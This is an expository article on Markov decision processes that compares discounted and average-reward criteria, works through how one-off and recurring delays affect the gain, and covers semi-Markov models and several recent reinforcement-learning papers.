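# Discounting, average reward and delay in infinite-horizon Markov decision processes

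## Markov decision processes and two ways to score an endless stream of rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step a decision-maker, or agent, observes the state of a system and picks an action. The state and action together determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. Operations researchers developed the theory from the 1950s on for problems such as stock control and machine repair. It now also underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act from rewards. Many of these problems have no natural last step, so the agent collects an endless stream of rewards. Comparing ways of acting then requires a rule that turns each stream into a number. The two most common rules are a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less, and the long-run average reward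 per step, which a single finite delay does not change.

An early application was catalogue mailing at the American retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company. Howard (2002), who worked on the problem in the 1950s, described a model with about 50 states and a transition every season. Each action was a choice of which catalogues to mail, and the reward was the marginal profit from a transition, less the cost of the catalogues. A mailing also affected which state came next, so the best rule was not the one with the highest expected profit in the coming season. The model predicted a rise of a few percent in the profitability of the catalogue business, worth several million dollars a year.

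In the *Introduction* to their handbook on the subject, Feinberg and Shwartz define an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so a modeller who thinks the past matters has to include the relevant part of it in the state. An MDP is finite if it has finitely many states and actions.

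A policy is a complete rule for acting. In the most general case, the choice of action may depend on the whole history so far and on chance. A stationary policy chooses based on the current state alone, in the same way at every step, and it is deterministic if it also involves no randomness. (Feinberg and Shwartz warn that authors disagree on whether "stationary" already excludes randomising.) A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, at most the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, as *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) notes. With 50 states and two actions in each, that comes to about 1.1 quadrillion policies, too many to try one by one.

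### From the plain sum to two workable scores

Over a fixed number of steps, the usual score is the expected total reward. For an infinite horizon, Kallenberg writes in *Finite State and Action MDPs* that the right choice is "less obvious". The total can still be used in some infinite-horizon problems. Van Roy (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 03*, gives the example of a vendor selling concert tickets. Every reward after the night of the concert is 0, so the infinite sum equals the takings up to that night.

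Total reward can fail to rank policies when the rewards never stop. A policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 at every step both have infinite totals, although the second earns more at every step. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, rule out any comparison that involves an infinite total.

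Write R(t) for the reward at step t, with time counted from 0. The discounted value of a policy from a starting state s is

> the expected value of R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + γ³R(3) + …

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. It can stand for an interest rate, for impatience, or for the chance that the process stops. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so if no reward is larger than M in size, the discounted value cannot be larger than M/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 the stream of ones is worth 10 and the stream of twos is worth 20. The alternating stream, which had no total at all, is worth 1/(1+γ), or about 0.53.

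The gain of a policy from state s is its long-run average reward per step:

> the limit, as T grows without bound, of (1/T) × the expected value of R(0) + R(1) + … + R(T−1)

The same three streams have gains of 1, 2 and 0. A chapter on average reward in the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* describes the best achievable average as a measure of reward far into the future, "neglecting short-term behavior". *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) notes that the limit of the average reward always exists for a stationary policy in a finite MDP. It can fail to exist for a policy that changes over time. Suppose an agent earns 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. Its average keeps swinging between roughly 1/3 and 2/3, so it has no limit. General definitions therefore often use a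 lower or an upper limit instead.

Howard (1960) introduced the average into the theory in his book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. It is less clear who introduced the discounted sum. Dewanto and Gallagher credit Bellman with studying it in 1957 and Blackwell with taking it up in 1962 to avoid infinite totals. But Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, uses no discount factor. His motivating problem is to find the inspection and repair policy for a machine that wears out that gives the lowest expected cost per item produced. His theorem concerns undiscounted totals over N stages and shows that, under certain conditions, the best total grows like N times a constant r, the highest long-run average any fixed set of decisions can reach. This constant is the gain, though Bellman does not call it that. Schweitzer and Federgruen, in *The Asymptotic Behavior of Undiscounted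 Value Iteration in Markov Decision Problems*, also name Bellman and Howard as the first to study the undiscounted equations. The credit for discounting presumably refers to something else Bellman wrote around then, perhaps his book *Dynamic Programming* of the same year.

Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) credits Howard's book with solving the discounted problem. Blackwell himself was interested in the case without discounting, which he called "substantially more difficult" and approached as a limit of discounted problems. Howard had computed the Sears policy under both objectives, so neither can be credited to one man alone.

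### Why simple policies are enough

In a finite MDP, the discounted and average-reward objectives each have an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a standard result and cites Martin Puterman's textbook for it. Policies that use memory or randomness cannot do better.

With discounted rewards, an agent in a given state at step t faces the same problem as if it had started there at step 0, except that every reward is multiplied by γ^t. This common factor doesn't change which action is best, so the best action doesn't depend on t or on the history before the current state.

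Van Roy's argument for the gain is more geometric. It assumes, for simplicity, that each stationary policy settles into a single long-run pattern, whatever the starting state. The policy then spends a definite fraction of its steps on each state-action pair, and the gain is the sum of the pairs' rewards weighted by these fractions. The process must enter each state as often as it leaves it, which puts linear constraints on the fractions. The achievable sets of fractions therefore form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. A linear quantity such as the gain reaches its maximum over a polytope at some corner, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Feinberg and Shwartz, who cite Blackwell and Cyrus Derman (both 1962), state the existence result for finite MDPs without Van Roy's assumption.

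Van Roy's counterexample shows why finiteness matters here. It has one state and infinitely many actions, numbered from 1, where action a gives a reward of 1 − 1/a. Every stationary policy has a gain below 1. An agent that plays action 1, then 2, then 3, and so on has a long-run average reward of exactly 1, but its policy is not stationary because the action depends on the time step.

Existence also leaves open whether the two objectives select the same policy. They may not, and two different discount factors may not either.

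### Transient states and recurrent classes

Under a stationary policy, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities and involves no choices. The chain's long-run behavior depends on which states it can leave and never return to.

An example chain has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, the process stays in A with probability 1/2, moves to B with probability 3/8 and moves to D with probability 1/8. It always moves from B to C and from C back to B, and it never leaves D. The reward is 0 in A and B, 2 in C and 3 in D.

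State A is transient because the process eventually leaves it and cannot return. Dewanto and Gallagher classify a state as transient if the expected number of visits to it, starting from itself, is finite, and as recurrent if that number is infinite. For A, the number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. B and C together form a recurrent class, a set of states that the process never leaves once inside and in which it visits every state again and again. D is a recurrent class by itself.

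From B or C the rewards alternate between 0 and 2, so the gain is 1, and from D it is 3. From A the process ends up in B and C with probability 3/4 and in D with probability 1/4, so the gain is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5. Each run from A averages either 1 or 3 in the long run, and the gain is the expectation over the two. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that, in general, the gain from any state is the average of the rewards of the recurrent classes, weighted by the probability of ending up in each. This rule also covers periodic chains such as the pair B and C. A process that starts in B is there at every even step and never at an odd one, so the probability of finding it in B never converges, but the average over time does.

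### How the states of an MDP connect

Each policy in an MDP produces its own chain, so whether the best achievable gain depends on the starting state is a question of which states the agent can reach under some policy. Bellman had already encountered this issue in 1957. His theorem assumed that every decision gives every transition a positive probability, but he remarked that the assumption could be weakened a good deal, provided the equations still describe one interlinked system rather than two separate systems lumped together.

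In a simple MDP with two rooms, East and West, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in East and 2 for each step in West. In either room, it can stay or move to the other. This MDP is communicating, because for every pair of states some stationary policy leads from one to the other with positive probability. An MDP is unichain if every stationary policy produces a single recurrent class, plus perhaps some transient states. This one is not unichain, because the policy of always staying produces two recurrent classes, one for each room. If the agent could not stay in East, the MDP would be unichain.

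Suppose the original two rooms also have a porch that leads only into East and can't be re-entered. The porch is transient under every policy, and the MDP is weakly communicating, meaning that apart from states that are transient under every policy, every state can be reached from every other under some policy. All unichain MDPs are weakly communicating. In a weakly communicating MDP the optimal gain is the same from every starting state, a standard fact that *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (2025) relies on. Here the optimal gain is 2, because an agent that starts in East or on the porch can go to West and stay there. A suboptimal policy can still have different gains from different states. For example, "stay in both rooms" has a gain of 1 from East and 2 from West.

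If the door between the rooms is locked, even the optimal gain depends on the starting state. It is 1 from East or the porch and 2 from West. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) treats this general case, in which the optimal gain need not be the same from every state. Dewanto and Gallagher use "multichain" only for MDPs in which at least one stationary policy produces two or more recurrent classes, a definition that covers the two rooms with an open door, but they note that other authors apply the word to any MDP.

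Weak communication is sufficient but not necessary for a constant optimal gain. If the door opens only from East to West, the MDP is not weakly communicating, because an agent in West cannot reach East but an agent in East can stay there for ever. The optimal gain is still 2 from every state.

### Near and Far

A very small MDP is enough to set the two objectives against each other. The agent starts at step 0 and chooses once between two options. Near pays 1 at every step from the start. Far pays 0 for d steps and then 1.1 at every step for ever. With d = 3 the two streams begin like this:

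| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The MDP behind the table has a starting state with two actions, Near and Far. Near pays 1 and leads to a final state that pays 1 at every step and that the process never leaves. Far pays 0 and leads through d − 1 waiting states, which also pay 0, to another final state that pays 1.1 at every step and that the process never leaves. All rewards and transitions are deterministic, and only the starting state offers a choice, so there are two deterministic stationary policies to compare. The two final states are separate recurrent classes with no route between them, so the MDP is not weakly communicating and the agent cannot reverse its choice. The starting state and the waiting states are transient under both policies, so Far's delay is a one-off that occurs before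 the process reaches its final state. The number d can be arbitrarily large but must be finite.

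## Why the average reward ignores a delay that happens once

Far has a gain of 1.1 for any finite wait. A one-off delay reduces the total reward by a fixed amount, and its effect on the average shrinks to zero as that amount is divided by more and more steps.

### A delay of fixed length

Suppose that no reward is larger than M in size. Some such M always exists in a finite MDP, which has only finitely many expected rewards. Take two streams that differ only in their first d rewards. At each of those steps the rewards differ by at most 2M, so over the first T steps (with T at least d) the totals differ by at most 2Md. The two T-step averages therefore differ by at most

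> 2Md/T

With M and d fixed, this bound goes to 0 as T grows, so if one stream has a gain, the other has the same gain.

A delay pushes the whole stream back by d steps instead of altering its first d rewards. Call the original stream x(0), x(1), x(2), … and let the delayed stream begin with d waiting rewards before x(0). Over the first T steps, the delayed total contains the d waiting rewards and lacks the last d rewards of the original total, x(T−d) to x(T−1). Every other reward appears in both totals, so they again differ by at most 2Md and the same bound applies.

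For Far the sum is exact. Its total over T steps is 1.1 × (T − d), so its average is 1.1 − 1.1d/T.

| Steps so far | Near | Far, d = 10 | Far, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.089 | 0 |
| 10 million | 1 | 1.100 | 0.990 |
| 100 million | 1 | 1.100 | 1.089 |
| Limit (gain) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Far's running average catches up with Near's after 11d steps, which is 110 steps for the short wait and 11 million for the long one. In the limit, both versions of Far have the same average reward, which is higher than Near's. As Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) state in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, the average ignores any return that the agent gathers in finite time.

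The proof depends on fixing d before letting T grow. For any T, however large, a delay longer than T gives an average of 0, so no horizon is long enough for the gain to be a good guide for every d at once.

### A delay of random length

The argument also covers a wait of random length D, if D is finite with probability 1. In any run, the wait takes up min(D, T) of the first T steps, so the delayed and undelayed averages differ by at most 2M × min(D, T)/T. It remains to show that the expected share of steps spent waiting, E[min(D, T)/T], goes to 0 as T grows.

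Pick any cutoff k. If the wait lasts k steps or fewer, its share is at most k/T. If it lasts longer, its share is at most 1. The expected share is therefore at most

> k/T + P(D > k)

Because D is finite with probability 1, the second term is arbitrarily small for large enough k. With that k fixed, the first term goes to 0 as T grows.

This proof does not use the mean of D, so the result holds even when that mean is infinite. For example, the wait could last 2 steps with probability 1/2, 4 steps with probability 1/4, 8 steps with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible length adds 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite. Yet the expected number of waiting steps among the first 1,024 is only 11. The ten lengths up to 1,024 contribute one step each, and the longer waits, which have a total probability of 1/1,024 and fill all 1,024 steps, together contribute one more. A version of Far with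 this wait would average about 1.088 over those steps, and its gain would still be 1.1 even though the expected reward lost to waiting is infinite.

A stationary policy in a finite MDP cannot produce a wait with an infinite mean. For some number of steps n and some probability p above 0, the policy has at least probability p of reaching a recurrent class within n steps from every transient state. The chance of still being in a transient state is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − p every n steps, and the mean wait is at most n/p. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, call the mean wait from the worst starting state the policy's transient time. An infinite mean requires either infinitely many states or an agent with memory, which can draw the length of the wait in advance and count it off.

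### What a gain-optimal policy may do before it settles

The gain from a state is the average of the recurrent classes' gains, weighted by the probability of ending up in each, so a policy's choices in transient states can affect the gain only by changing those probabilities. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) sets out the standard way to split a policy's transition matrix into blocks for moves among transient states, moves from transient states into each recurrent class, and moves within each class. The first two kinds of block are enough to compute the probability of ending up in each class.

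In the four-state chain from the introduction, the process is three times as likely to leave A for the B–C class as for D, and the gain from A is 1.5. If the probability of staying in A rises from 1/2 to 0.999999 and the ratio between the exits stays the same, the process spends a million steps in A on average instead of 2. But the probabilities of ending in the B–C class and in D are still 3/4 and 1/4, so the gain is still 1.5. Changing the reward in A from 0 to −5 doesn't change the gain either.

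The optimality equations for general MDPs have the same structure. They form a nested pair, which *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* writes out state by state. With the sums running over next states s′, the gain equation is

> g(s) = max over all actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

and the relative-value equation is

> g(s) + h(s) = max over the actions a that attain the maximum in the gain equation of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ]

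Here g is the optimal gain and h is a relative value, which measures how good each state is as a starting point after subtracting the gain. The two equations have infinitely many solutions, all with the same g. Any policy whose actions attain both maxima in every state is gain-optimal.

The gain equation contains neither rewards nor a count of steps. An action satisfies it if the best gain available afterwards is, in expectation, as high as the best gain available before. Rewards appear only in the relative-value equation, which compares the actions that satisfy the gain equation. When the optimal gain is the same from every state, every action satisfies the gain equation, so the relative-value equation alone determines the choice between actions. Zurek and Chen describe the gain equation as solving the navigation problem of steering towards the best recurrent class.

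In the Near and Far example, the gain equation at the start takes the larger of 1 and 1.1, which eliminates Near. The wait does affect h. If h is 0 in Far's final state, it falls by 1.1 with each step back from there, so at the start it is −1.1d, or −1.1 million for the long wait. But Near has already been eliminated, so this figure is never compared with what Near would have earned.

The restriction on the relative-value equation excludes Near. If h is 0 in both final states and the maximum runs over all actions, Near scores 1 and Far scores −1.1(d − 1), so Near has the higher score for every d. Zurek and Chen, citing Puterman's textbook, note that the restriction becomes unnecessary if one adds a large enough multiple of the gain to h. In this example the multiple has to be at least 11d − 1. Adding the step on which the agent chooses gives 11d, the number of steps Far needs to catch up.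 The restricted equation has the same effect as using a horizon beyond the catch-up point, however late that point is.

An identity that Zurek and Chen prove shows how much freedom remains. If h solves the relative-value equation, the gap between the optimal gain and a policy's gain, from a given start, is the sum of two parts:

> over transient states: expected number of visits × the drop in optimal gain that the policy's action causes there
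>
> over recurrent states: long-run share of steps × the action's shortfall in the relative-value equation

No term can be negative, so a policy is gain-optimal only if they are all 0. In its recurrent states it has to satisfy both equations. In its transient states it has to satisfy only the gain equation, because the long-run share of steps spent there is 0. It may wait, wander or collect terrible rewards, so long as it keeps its probabilities of ending up in the best classes it can reach. (Strictly, it may also exchange one mix of classes for another with the same average gain.)

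Which states are transient depends on the policy, so an agent cannot wait for ever without lowering its gain. Suppose Far's first waiting state had an extra action that stayed there for one more step at a reward of 0. This action would satisfy the gain equation, since the optimal gain is 1.1 both before and after it. An agent that stayed with probability 0.999999 at each step, and otherwise moved on, would still have a gain of 1.1. An agent that always stayed would have a gain of 0, because the waiting state would become a recurrent class, where the shortfall of 1.1 counts in full. The gain therefore jumps from 1.1 to 0 when the probability of moving on reaches 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik mention this kind of discontinuity, in which a tiny change in a policy can change its gain drastically, as one of the technical difficulties of the average-reward objective.

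### Delay and risk

What happens early on can still matter to a gain-maximising agent. An early step can make the best recurrent class unreachable, which permanently lowers the gain the agent can achieve.

Suppose the agent has two routes to a final state that gives a reward of 1.1 at every step. The detour takes a million steps with a reward of 0 and always arrives. The shortcut takes one step, but with probability 1% it ends in a loop where the reward is always 0. The gain of the shortcut is 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 and the gain of the detour is 1.1, so an agent that maximizes gain takes the detour.

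In 99 runs out of 100, the shortcut puts the agent permanently ahead by about 1.1 million units of reward. In the remaining run, it loses 1.1 per step forever. The lead adds nothing to the long-run average, but the permanent loss lowers that run's average by the full 1.1. The detour takes about 100 million steps to catch up in expected total reward. This catch-up time is roughly the length of the detour divided by the probability of disaster, so with a risk of one in a billion it would be 10^15 steps, and an agent maximizing average reward would still take the detour.

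This isn't risk aversion in the usual sense, because the gain is an expectation and the agent will accept a risk if the expected reward is high enough. If the detour led to a state with a reward of 1.08, the agent would take the shortcut despite its 1% chance of ruin.

A long wait can also add risk. If each of the million steps on the detour had a one in 100 million chance of ending in the zero loop, the agent would arrive about 99% of the time and the detour's gain would fall to about 1.089, almost level with the shortcut. The detour's length would then matter, but only because each extra step is another chance to fail. Conversely, a disaster that the agent is sure to escape eventually is only a delay. If the zero loop had an exit to the 1.1 state that the agent found with a one in a million chance per step, the shortcut would have a gain of 1.1 and tie with the safe detour.

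It therefore matters whether a mistake can be undone. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* uses this distinction to separate weakly communicating MDPs, where some policy can always bring the process back, from other MDPs. Its examples of irreversible mistakes are a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb again and one that damages its components on a risky route. Boutilier and Puterman (1995), in *Process-Oriented Planning and Average-Reward Optimality*, had already given the examples of "unclimbable" stairs and a broken egg, and thought such cases were not rare in planning problems.

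Zurek and Chen call an action "gain-dropping" if it lowers the best gain the agent can expect. Every such action has some chance of leading to a state from which no policy is certain to return. If the optimal gain is the same from every state, no action is gain-dropping, but the transient time can still be arbitrarily long.

### The complaint that too many policies are optimal

The gain is often criticised for the freedom it allows in transient states. Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, call it "underselective", meaning that it can leave many policies tied for best when a sensible person would prefer some to others. In their two-state example, one action in the initial state gives a reward of 100 and the other gives 1. Both lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 for ever, so both have a gain of 1, and an agent that considers only the gain has no reason to take the 100.

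Their other example is a warehouse manager who has found that the lowest long-run average cost comes from reordering whenever stock falls below a level s and refilling to a level S. The manager could follow any other ordering policy for any finite time, then switch to this one, and still achieve the optimal average cost. A wait of 10 steps and a wait of a million tie for the same reason. Lewis and Puterman would break such ties with the bias, the total by which a policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its gain.

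Boone and Tuynman (2026) make the same complaint in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, calling the gain "often too asymptotic". This matters in practice because an algorithm that guarantees only the best gain may return any of the policies tied for it. Mahadevan (1996), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed a wide range of learning algorithms and found that several provably reach gain-optimal policies, but none could reliably find those that also maximise the reward collected on the way to a goal state.

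Thirty years later the difficulty remains, though there are now ways to work around it. The base algorithm in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* learns which regions of the state space the agent should stay in and which it should leave. For each region to leave, it chooses an exit and a policy that reaches it. The resulting policy is gain-optimal but, according to the paper, can perform poorly before the agent settles in a region where it should stay. Two other algorithms in the paper use relative values or an approximation of the optimal bias, and both consistently did better in this early phase in preliminary experiments.

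The complaint does not apply to systems whose early phase is negligible. Boutilier and Puterman describe an office robot that fetches mail, delivers coffee and keeps a laboratory tidy. Mail keeps arriving, the user keeps wanting coffee and the laboratory keeps getting messy, so the robot has no final goal after which it can stop. They argue that steady-state performance matters most in such a process, and that the average reward per step is the most appropriate measure. This is reasonable when the bound 2Md/T is small. If the robot runs for five years and its first hour goes badly, d/T is about 0.002%.

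Puterman co-authored both the complaint and the reply, and the two are compatible. Lewis and Puterman keep the gain as the primary objective and use the bias only to choose among policies that already maximise it. The bias therefore favours a wait of 10 steps over a wait of a million when the gains are equal. It doesn't address the objection that a million steps is too long to wait for an extra 0.1 per step, because Far has the higher gain and a tie-breaker can't select Near. The appeal to long-running systems may not answer this objection either, since with a wait of a million steps, Far has the higher total only if the system runs for more than 11 million steps.

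## Delays that recur and the price of time

A delay inside a recurrent class repeats on every circuit, so the total time lost to it grows in proportion to the length of the run. Because its share of the steps never shrinks to zero, the delay changes the gain.

### Reward per cycle over steps per cycle

Under a stationary policy, a cycle is the stretch of a run between consecutive visits to any one chosen recurrent state. Because the process is Markov and the policy never changes, the cycles are independent repetitions of the same random experiment, each with its own total reward and number of steps.

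After n cycles, the average reward per step is the total reward divided by the total number of steps. Divide both totals by n. By the law of large numbers, the first then approaches the expected reward of a cycle and the second approaches its expected length, so

> gain = expected reward per cycle / expected cycle length

This is the renewal-reward formula. A run of T steps usually stops partway through a cycle, but the unfinished cycle's share of the run goes to zero as T grows.

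Suppose an agent at a home state can repeatedly take either of two loops. Loop A gives a reward of 10 and takes 10 steps, while loop B gives a reward of 12 and takes 13 steps.

| | Reward per circuit | Steps per circuit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop A | 10 | 10 | 1.000 |
| Loop A after a single wait of a million steps | 10 | 10 | 1.000 |
| Loop A with one extra step on every circuit | 10 | 11 | 0.909 |
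| Loop B | 12 | 13 | 0.923 |

Adding one step without reward to every circuit of A makes B the better choice. If A instead has a single delay of a million steps, it remains the better choice, although its running average takes about 13 million steps to overtake B's.

If the extra step occurs with probability p on each circuit, A's expected cycle length is 10 + p, and B is better when p exceeds 5/6. Cycle length affects the gain only through its mean, so a loop that yields a reward of 10 and takes either 1 step or 19 steps, with equal probability, has the same gain as A without the extra step.

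Delays can also recur forever without lowering the gain, if they become rare enough. Suppose the extra step occurs only on circuits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The first million circuits then contain only 20 delays, and the gain stays at 1. A stationary policy in a finite MDP cannot produce this pattern, because it would have to count circuits.

The extra step lowers A's gain because the step's reward is below the old gain of 1. If the reward were w, the new gain would be (10 + w)/11, a weighted average of w and the old gain. A recurring wait with a reward above 1 per step would therefore raise the gain.

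### Actions that take different amounts of time

The agent makes only one real choice per circuit, so we can treat the whole circuit as a single action with a duration. A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is an MDP in which actions can take different amounts of time. The durations may be random and need not be whole numbers.

In *Markov-Renewal Programming*, Jewell (1962) extended Howard's methods to Markov-renewal processes. He published the infinite-horizon results in 1963 as *Markov-Renewal Programming. II*. In his model, the time between two transitions has a probability distribution that depends on the present state, the action and the next state. Each transition earns a fixed sum plus a running reward per unit of time. Later work often cites Ross (1970) for the model.

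When durations vary, the policy with the highest average reward per decision may not have the highest average per unit of time. Jewell's example has a single state that the process re-enters after a time ν with a reward R. The largest R gives the highest average per transition, while the largest R/ν gives the highest average per unit of time. In the two-loop example, B is better per circuit but A is better per step. An agent that maximised reward per circuit would ignore recurring delays. Jewell called the disagreement between the two averages "disturbing". He also showed that as the discounting of time vanishes, the limiting criterion is the average per unit of time, not the average per transition.

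When the optimal gain g is the same from every state, the optimality equation for reward per unit of time is

> h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) − g × τ(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward over the whole action, τ(s, a) is its expected duration, and h is again a relative value. If every duration is 1, this is the relative-value equation for ordinary MDPs with g moved to the other side. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, give two conditions for a finite SMDP. The expected rewards and durations must be finite, and for some positive length of time, every action must have a chance of lasting longer. The second condition rules out infinitely many transitions in a finite time. Under these conditions, a stationary policy that attains the maximum in every state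 is optimal.

### The gain as a price

The term g × τ accounts for the time an action takes by subtracting g, the average reward per unit of time under the best policy, for each unit. An action is worth taking if its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, minus g × τ, is at least as high as the same total for any alternative.

With only the home state, h cancels and the equation becomes

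> 0 = max(10 − 10g, 12 − 13g)

The solution is g = 1. At this value A breaks even and B loses 1, because B's extra reward of 2 takes 3 extra steps. With the extra step on A, the first term becomes 10 − 11g and the solution falls to 12/13. B now breaks even and A loses about 0.15.

The price of time depends on the whole problem, so a recurring delay can reverse a choice even if it affects both options equally. Suppose the agent must recharge for 10 steps, without reward, after every circuit of either loop. A's gain is then 10/20 = 0.5 and B's is 12/23, or about 0.522. Recharging lowers the value of a step, so B's 3 additional steps are now worth about 1.57, less than its additional reward of 2. The better choice switches from A to B when recharging takes more than 5 steps. A one-off delay common to both loops can't cause this switch, because it leaves g unchanged.

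Each step of a one-off delay still loses g in reward, but the loss appears only in h. In the Near and Far example, h at the start of Far was −1.1d, a loss of 1.1 for each of the d steps of waiting.

*Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (Fruit and Lazaric, 2017) uses the same price of time to measure how much a learning agent loses before it finds the best policy. This loss, called regret, is the elapsed time multiplied by the optimal gain, minus the reward collected. Ten circuits of B take 130 steps and earn 120, so their regret is 10 when the original A is available.

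Fruit and Lazaric also describe a standard way to turn an SMDP into an ordinary MDP with the same optimal gain. It replaces each action's reward with its reward per unit of time, and the action's duration with a chance of staying in the same state at each short clock tick. With one tick per step, loop A becomes a process that gives a reward of 1 per tick and has a 1 in 10 chance of finishing at each tick. The conversion uses only the mean duration, so two SMDPs that differ only in how much their durations vary have the same optimal gain.

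### Two definitions of reward per unit of time

One definition of the average is the limit, as t grows, of the expected reward up to time t divided by t. Another is the limit, as n grows, of the expected reward from the first n decisions divided by the expected time they take. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) uses the second.

For a stationary policy with a single recurrent class, both definitions give the renewal-reward ratio. Fruit and Lazaric prove that in any communicating SMDP with finite expected rewards and durations, the highest achievable value is also the same under both definitions, and a single stationary policy attains it. Their proof draws on Ross for the second definition.

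The definitions can disagree when a policy has several recurrent classes. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent permanently into one of two loops. The fast loop takes 1 step and gives a reward of 1, and the slow loop takes 10 steps and gives no reward. After a long time, half of all runs have earned about 1 per step and half have earned nothing, so the first definition gives 0.5. After n circuits, the expected reward is n/2 and the expected time is 5.5n, so the second gives about 0.09. The second value is lower because slow runs take ten times as long to complete the same number of circuits, which gives them ten times the weight. A policy that earns a certain 0.3 per step would be worse than the coin under the first definition and better under the second.

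For stationary policies, the first definition weights the recurrent classes the same way the gain does in ordinary MDPs, so it is the natural extension of the gain.

### Learning the price from experience

An agent that does not know the rewards and durations in advance has to estimate the price of time as it learns. This problem arises in reinforcement learning when an agent chooses among options, which are courses of action that it follows until a stopping condition is met. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) models options as actions in an SMDP, as Fruit and Lazaric do. Yu and colleagues give an algorithm that learns the mean duration of each action along with its value. They prove that the algorithm's estimates approach the set of solutions of the optimality equation with probability 1 in weakly communicating SMDPs, given suitable step sizes,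 sufficiently regular updates and finite variances.

*A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different estimate of g, the average reward per unit time, for cases where rewards and durations drift over time. The paper compares it with two older algorithms. SMART divides all the reward so far by all the time so far. Relaxed-SMART divides a moving average of rewards by a moving average of durations, so recent experience counts for more. The new algorithm, Harmonic R-Learning, keeps SMART's rule for updating action values, which subtracts g times the duration from each reward, and changes only the estimate of g.

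The new estimate averages the reward rates of individual actions with a harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. This is the right average for speeds over equal distances. For example, a car that covers the same distance at 20 km/h and again at 40 km/h averages about 26.7 km/h, not 30. A harmonic mean does not work with zeros or mixed signs, so Shtossel and colleagues take separate harmonic means of the positive and negative rates, count each action with no reward as a zero, and weight the three groups by their number of actions.

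In a stationary process, the ratio of average reward to average duration converges to total reward over total time, even when rewards and durations depend on each other. The paper argues that this dependence makes the ratio wrong, but total reward over total time is its own stated objective. The harmonic mean generally does not converge to that objective. If every action takes 1 step and the rewards alternate between 1 and 9, the average is 5 per step and the harmonic mean is 1.8. This also contradicts the paper's claim that its estimate reduces to the ordinary average when all durations are 1.

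The way the algorithm treats unrewarded actions is a particular problem when delays recur. Suppose an agent alternates between an action that yields a reward of 10 in 1 step and an unrewarded wait of 9 steps. The true gain is 1, but the modified mean of the rates 10 and 0 is 5. If the wait grows to 99 steps, the gain falls to 0.1 and the estimate is still 5. The algorithm would still subtract more for a longer wait, since it multiplies the estimate by the duration, but the estimate would be 50 times too high.

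The paper's two experiments favour the new algorithm, but neither is a clean test of how well it estimates the gain. The first has two states and a choice between actions A and B. A's reward grows steadily, while B's rewards and durations oscillate and grow exponentially, with the rewards growing faster. The researchers trained each algorithm for 4 episodes of 1,000 steps, with 400 combinations of learning rates at each of 30 levels of difficulty, and counted a trial as a success if the algorithm chose B. Harmonic R-Learning had the highest success rate throughout, and the other two algorithms fell to 0% around the middle of the range. In the harder settings, however, B overtakes A only after training ends, at about step 4,500 in one example. An accurate estimate of the rates seen in training would favour A in those settings, so choosing B may reflect a bias in the estimate.

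The second experiment used minute-by-minute Bitcoin prices from 2012 to September 2025, split into 21 segments. Each minute the algorithm chose to buy or sell, and the action took between 5 and 45 seconds. Harmonic R-Learning did no better than the other algorithms when the durations were random. When larger rewards came with longer durations, it collected more reward than they did in most cases. But a new decision came every minute regardless of how long the last action had taken, so slow actions did not reduce the number of trades the agent could make. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the price of time in a process where delay does reduce the number of later actions.

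### Late observations and late actions

A delay can also lower the gain without making any circuit longer. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, distinguish observation delays, where the agent learns the state late; action delays, where its choice takes effect late; and cost delays, where it collects the cost of an action some steps after incurring it. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) credits them with the first discussion of MDPs with delays.

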